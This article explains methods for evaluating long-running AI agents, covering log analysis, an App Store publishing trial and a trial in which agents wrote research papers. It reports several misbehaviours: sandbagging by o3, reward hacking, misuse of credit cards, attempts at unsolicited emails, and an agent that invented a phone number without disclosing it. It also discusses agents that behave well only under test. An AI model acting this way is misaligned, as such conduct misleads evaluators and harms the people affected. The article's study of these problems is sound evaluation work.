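Critics object that log analysis relies on another fallible model, and that the money might be better spent on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Log analysis is also cheaper than running the agent, because the model reading the log goes through it only a few times, while the agent rereads its history at every step.

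The case for reading logs is convincing for short runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading logs with the help of a model uncovered agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. The leaderboard's logs total 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run, so many models could read the average log in full.

Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no amount of analysis is sure to find everything important in them. A model that can read 200,000 tokens at once would have to read a 100-million-token log in 500 pieces. If it wrongly flags 1% of pieces, it will raise an average of five false alarms in a run with no problems, and at least one in 99% of such runs. It may also miss problems that show up only when pieces are read together, such as the agent breaking an instruction in the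 fortieth hour that it received in the second.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that puts the events of a long run on one timeline, with links back to the log. It demonstrates the tool on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent delegated to sub-agents.

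Ordinary software can extract some facts from such a log without any model's judgment. It counted 57 messages from the human operator and eight times when the scaffold shortened the history. A search of three public registries found no match for 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with four of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A reviewer can then check the unmatched references, since a missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

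Working out what the agent was doing at each point takes judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. Only two outputs were labelled as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or some may have gone unlabelled, since each output could have only one label and ideas often come up in the middle of other work. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

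Agreement between the five labels is also weak evidence that they are right, because a model can make the same mistake five times. The reader was the same model as the agent, so it could miss the same things. Measuring the labels' accuracy would require experts to label a sample independently, which nobody has yet done for this run.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things that the result doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly on purpose. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have attributed the errors to ignorance.

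But the model's written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, as it did for more than a quarter of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark. Some reasoning may never reach the log. A written plan to cheat is good evidence of intent, while innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent acted honestly.

### An app for breathing exercises

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get an iPhone app into Apple's App Store. Developers have to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in compliance forms and satisfy outside reviewers. Coding benchmarks cover none of these steps, so the team asked the agent for only a simple app and focused on the submission.

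The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that supports long-running jobs. It had a virtual Mac with very broad permissions and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Success meant getting the app published, and the team also counted how often people had to help. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team fixed several faults after two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

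In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit the app. It then checked for a decision every five minutes for ten days. The run cost about $1,000, all but $25 of it spent on waiting. Waiting initially cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. The agent cut this to $3 an hour, without being prompted, by passing the checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter notes. Apple approved the app, and it went on sale in the App Store.

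People stepped in five times. Four had nothing to do with the agent's ability. The team restarted OpenClaw after a crash, gave the approval required before release, and dealt with security prompts that Apple doesn't let software click through. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had already received the login details it couldn't find. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored access key and carried on.

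The agent had asked for help with the login details, but it made up the phone number for Apple's form, using a number reserved for fiction. The team noticed only when they read the logs later. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors.

### What one published app can support

The trial proves that an agent available in early 2026 could get a simple app published with a little help. A single success is poor evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection. Approval also doesn't show that the app was good, since the reviewers let its defects through.

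Kapoor and colleagues see early warning as the main value of such a trial. They told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers would have to pay the set-up cost only once and could then submit apps in large numbers. The warning is useful even if the success rate is low, since a spammer who submits a thousand apps can tolerate many rejections. But one run can't show what share of the apps Apple would approve, or therefore whether the spam would be profitable.

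Kapoor and colleagues also argue that a real setting can be more practical than a simulated one. Evaluators can fix faults after a dry run, or even during the trial, whereas repairing a benchmark means releasing a new version and retesting older models. Building a realistic simulation of a complicated job may also cost more than using the real setting. But in a real setting, the agent's mistakes have real consequences. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch for such actions as they happen.

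They concede that these trials can't rank agents and that nobody can repeat one exactly, because Apple's review queue changes and a later agent with web access might find an account of the first attempt. Their remedy is to publish the logs, so that others can check the conclusions and look for things the team missed. The logs help resolve doubts about what happened in the run, but they can't show whether it would happen again.

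People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler for about $20,000, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days. Critics pointed to complaints that it couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program, without extra set-up. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the argument arose because the project never specified what it was measuring. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

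### Keeping a record of human help

Human help can change the result of a trial. Kapoor and colleagues describe one in which agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Claude Code and Codex both resorted to reward hacking when they worked alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Reporting only the success would credit the agent with its supervisors' ideas.

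Their rule is to allow help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and to record when, why and how people stepped in. In the App Store trial, they also told the agent in advance that some requests for help, such as with a CAPTCHA, wouldn't count against it. It also helps to record whether the agent asked for help or somebody noticed it was stuck, because an agent that stalls silently needs closer supervision.

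Deciding which obstacles are unrelated still takes judgment. Kapoor and colleagues count the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, which is reasonable if the question is what the model can do. A company that wants to leave OpenClaw running for ten days would count it as a product failure. With a full record, readers can count one intervention if they care about the model's ability, or all five if they want the agent to run unattended.

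### Two rejected research papers

In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues planned to publish a new trial every one to two months. The next, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting changes in data that make a model less accurate. Neither paper was public during the runs, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

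Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented machines. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and one settled on a method after five hours of exploration when it had planned 42. They then spent days qualifying negative results.

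The team intervened three times. They patched a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a more readable rewrite. The last two interventions went well beyond clearing an incidental obstacle. If the papers had been accepted, this help would have weakened any claim that the agents did the work alone. Because the papers failed anyway, it makes the negative result more convincing. The software fault could make the result less convincing, because the patch reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, losing some context each time. The team doubts that this mattered much, because both papers failed in similar ways.

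They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the mistakes. The model used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. This makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely cause, but the evidence covers only two questions and models from mid-2026.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and that these members may have more readily noticed failures in the logs that fitted this view. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or stuck to an early conclusion. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the evaluation.

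As a partial safeguard, 12 collaborators recorded predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. The team also released the reviews and logs, but withheld the detailed logs and agent-written paper from the study that was still unpublished.

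### Agents that know they are in a test

In both trials, the team told the agent it was being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues think hiding this is increasingly futile, because models are getting better at recognising tests and an agent with web access might find the team's published plans. A multi-day run gives an agent many more chances to come across such clues than a single question does.

They argue that awareness matters less in tests of ability than in tests of behaviour. An agent can't get an app published just by knowing that someone is watching, so success shows it can do the job. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent might be underperforming on purpose, as o3 planned to do. Even success can be misleading if awareness prompts the agent to look for published answers, as happened with some software benchmarks.

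When a test measures behaviour, good conduct is weaker evidence than bad conduct, because an agent may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary jobs but never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 80% of tests, evaluators will see it break the rule in only 2% of them. In the research trial, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but the agents knew that reviewers would judge their work, so this is limited evidence of how they behave when they don't expect to be judged.

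Telling an agent how evaluators will judge it can also cause bad behaviour. The App Store agent had been told that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent the phone number. An evaluator could test this by restarting the agent at that form many times, with and without the rule about help, and comparing how often it invents a number.
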